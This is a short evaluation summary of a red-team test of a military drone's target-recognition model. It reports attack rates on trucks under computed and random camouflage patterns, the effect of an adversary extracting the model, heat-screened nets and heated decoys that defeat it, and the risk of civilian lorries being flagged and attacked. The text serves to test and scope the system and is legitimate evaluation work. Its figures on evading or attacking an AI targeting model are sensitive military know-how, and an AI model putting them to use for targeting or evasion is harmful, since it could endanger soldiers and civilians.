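> The red team knew the cameras and the likely base models but not the drone's own model, and had four months and $1,500 per truck. A separate team had a copy of the model. Operators attacked 60 per cent of plain moving trucks and 42 per cent of those with a pattern computed without the model. A random pattern gave 47 per cent, so any benefit from computation is unproven. If the enemy extracts the current model, we expect about 28 per cent. One update raised this to about 44 per cent, though the second round was small. Nets with heat screens cut attacks on parked trucks from 58 to 8 per cent, and retraining didn't help. Operators attacked 52 per cent of heated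 decoys, so with four decoys per truck, only about one attack in five would hit a truck. Retraining raised the share of civilian lorries flagged from 0.5 to 1.4 per cent. Operators approved no attacks on 60 flagged lorries, so the true approval rate could be as high as 5 per cent. The test did not cover winter, night, towns, network intrusion, or ambulances and other protected vehicles.

On this evidence, a commander could reasonably use the drone against convoys on open roads in summer, but shouldn't assume a wood or depot has no trucks because the drone found none. The developers should protect the memory chip and look for a way to find screened trucks that doesn't depend on either camera, since more training pictures didn't help.

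The line about civilian lorries needs the most care. If 1,000 civilian lorries use the road each day and the drones see all of them, the retrained model flags about 14. At an approval rate of 5 per cent, operators would attack nearly five civilian lorries a week. The real rate may be far lower, but 60 reviews are too few to establish that. The testers would need reviews of about 300 flagged lorries, with no approvals, to bring the upper bound down to 1 per cent, which would still allow about one attack a week. They can collect those reviews from recorded traffic without more flights, and the commander should ask for them before accepting the retrained model.
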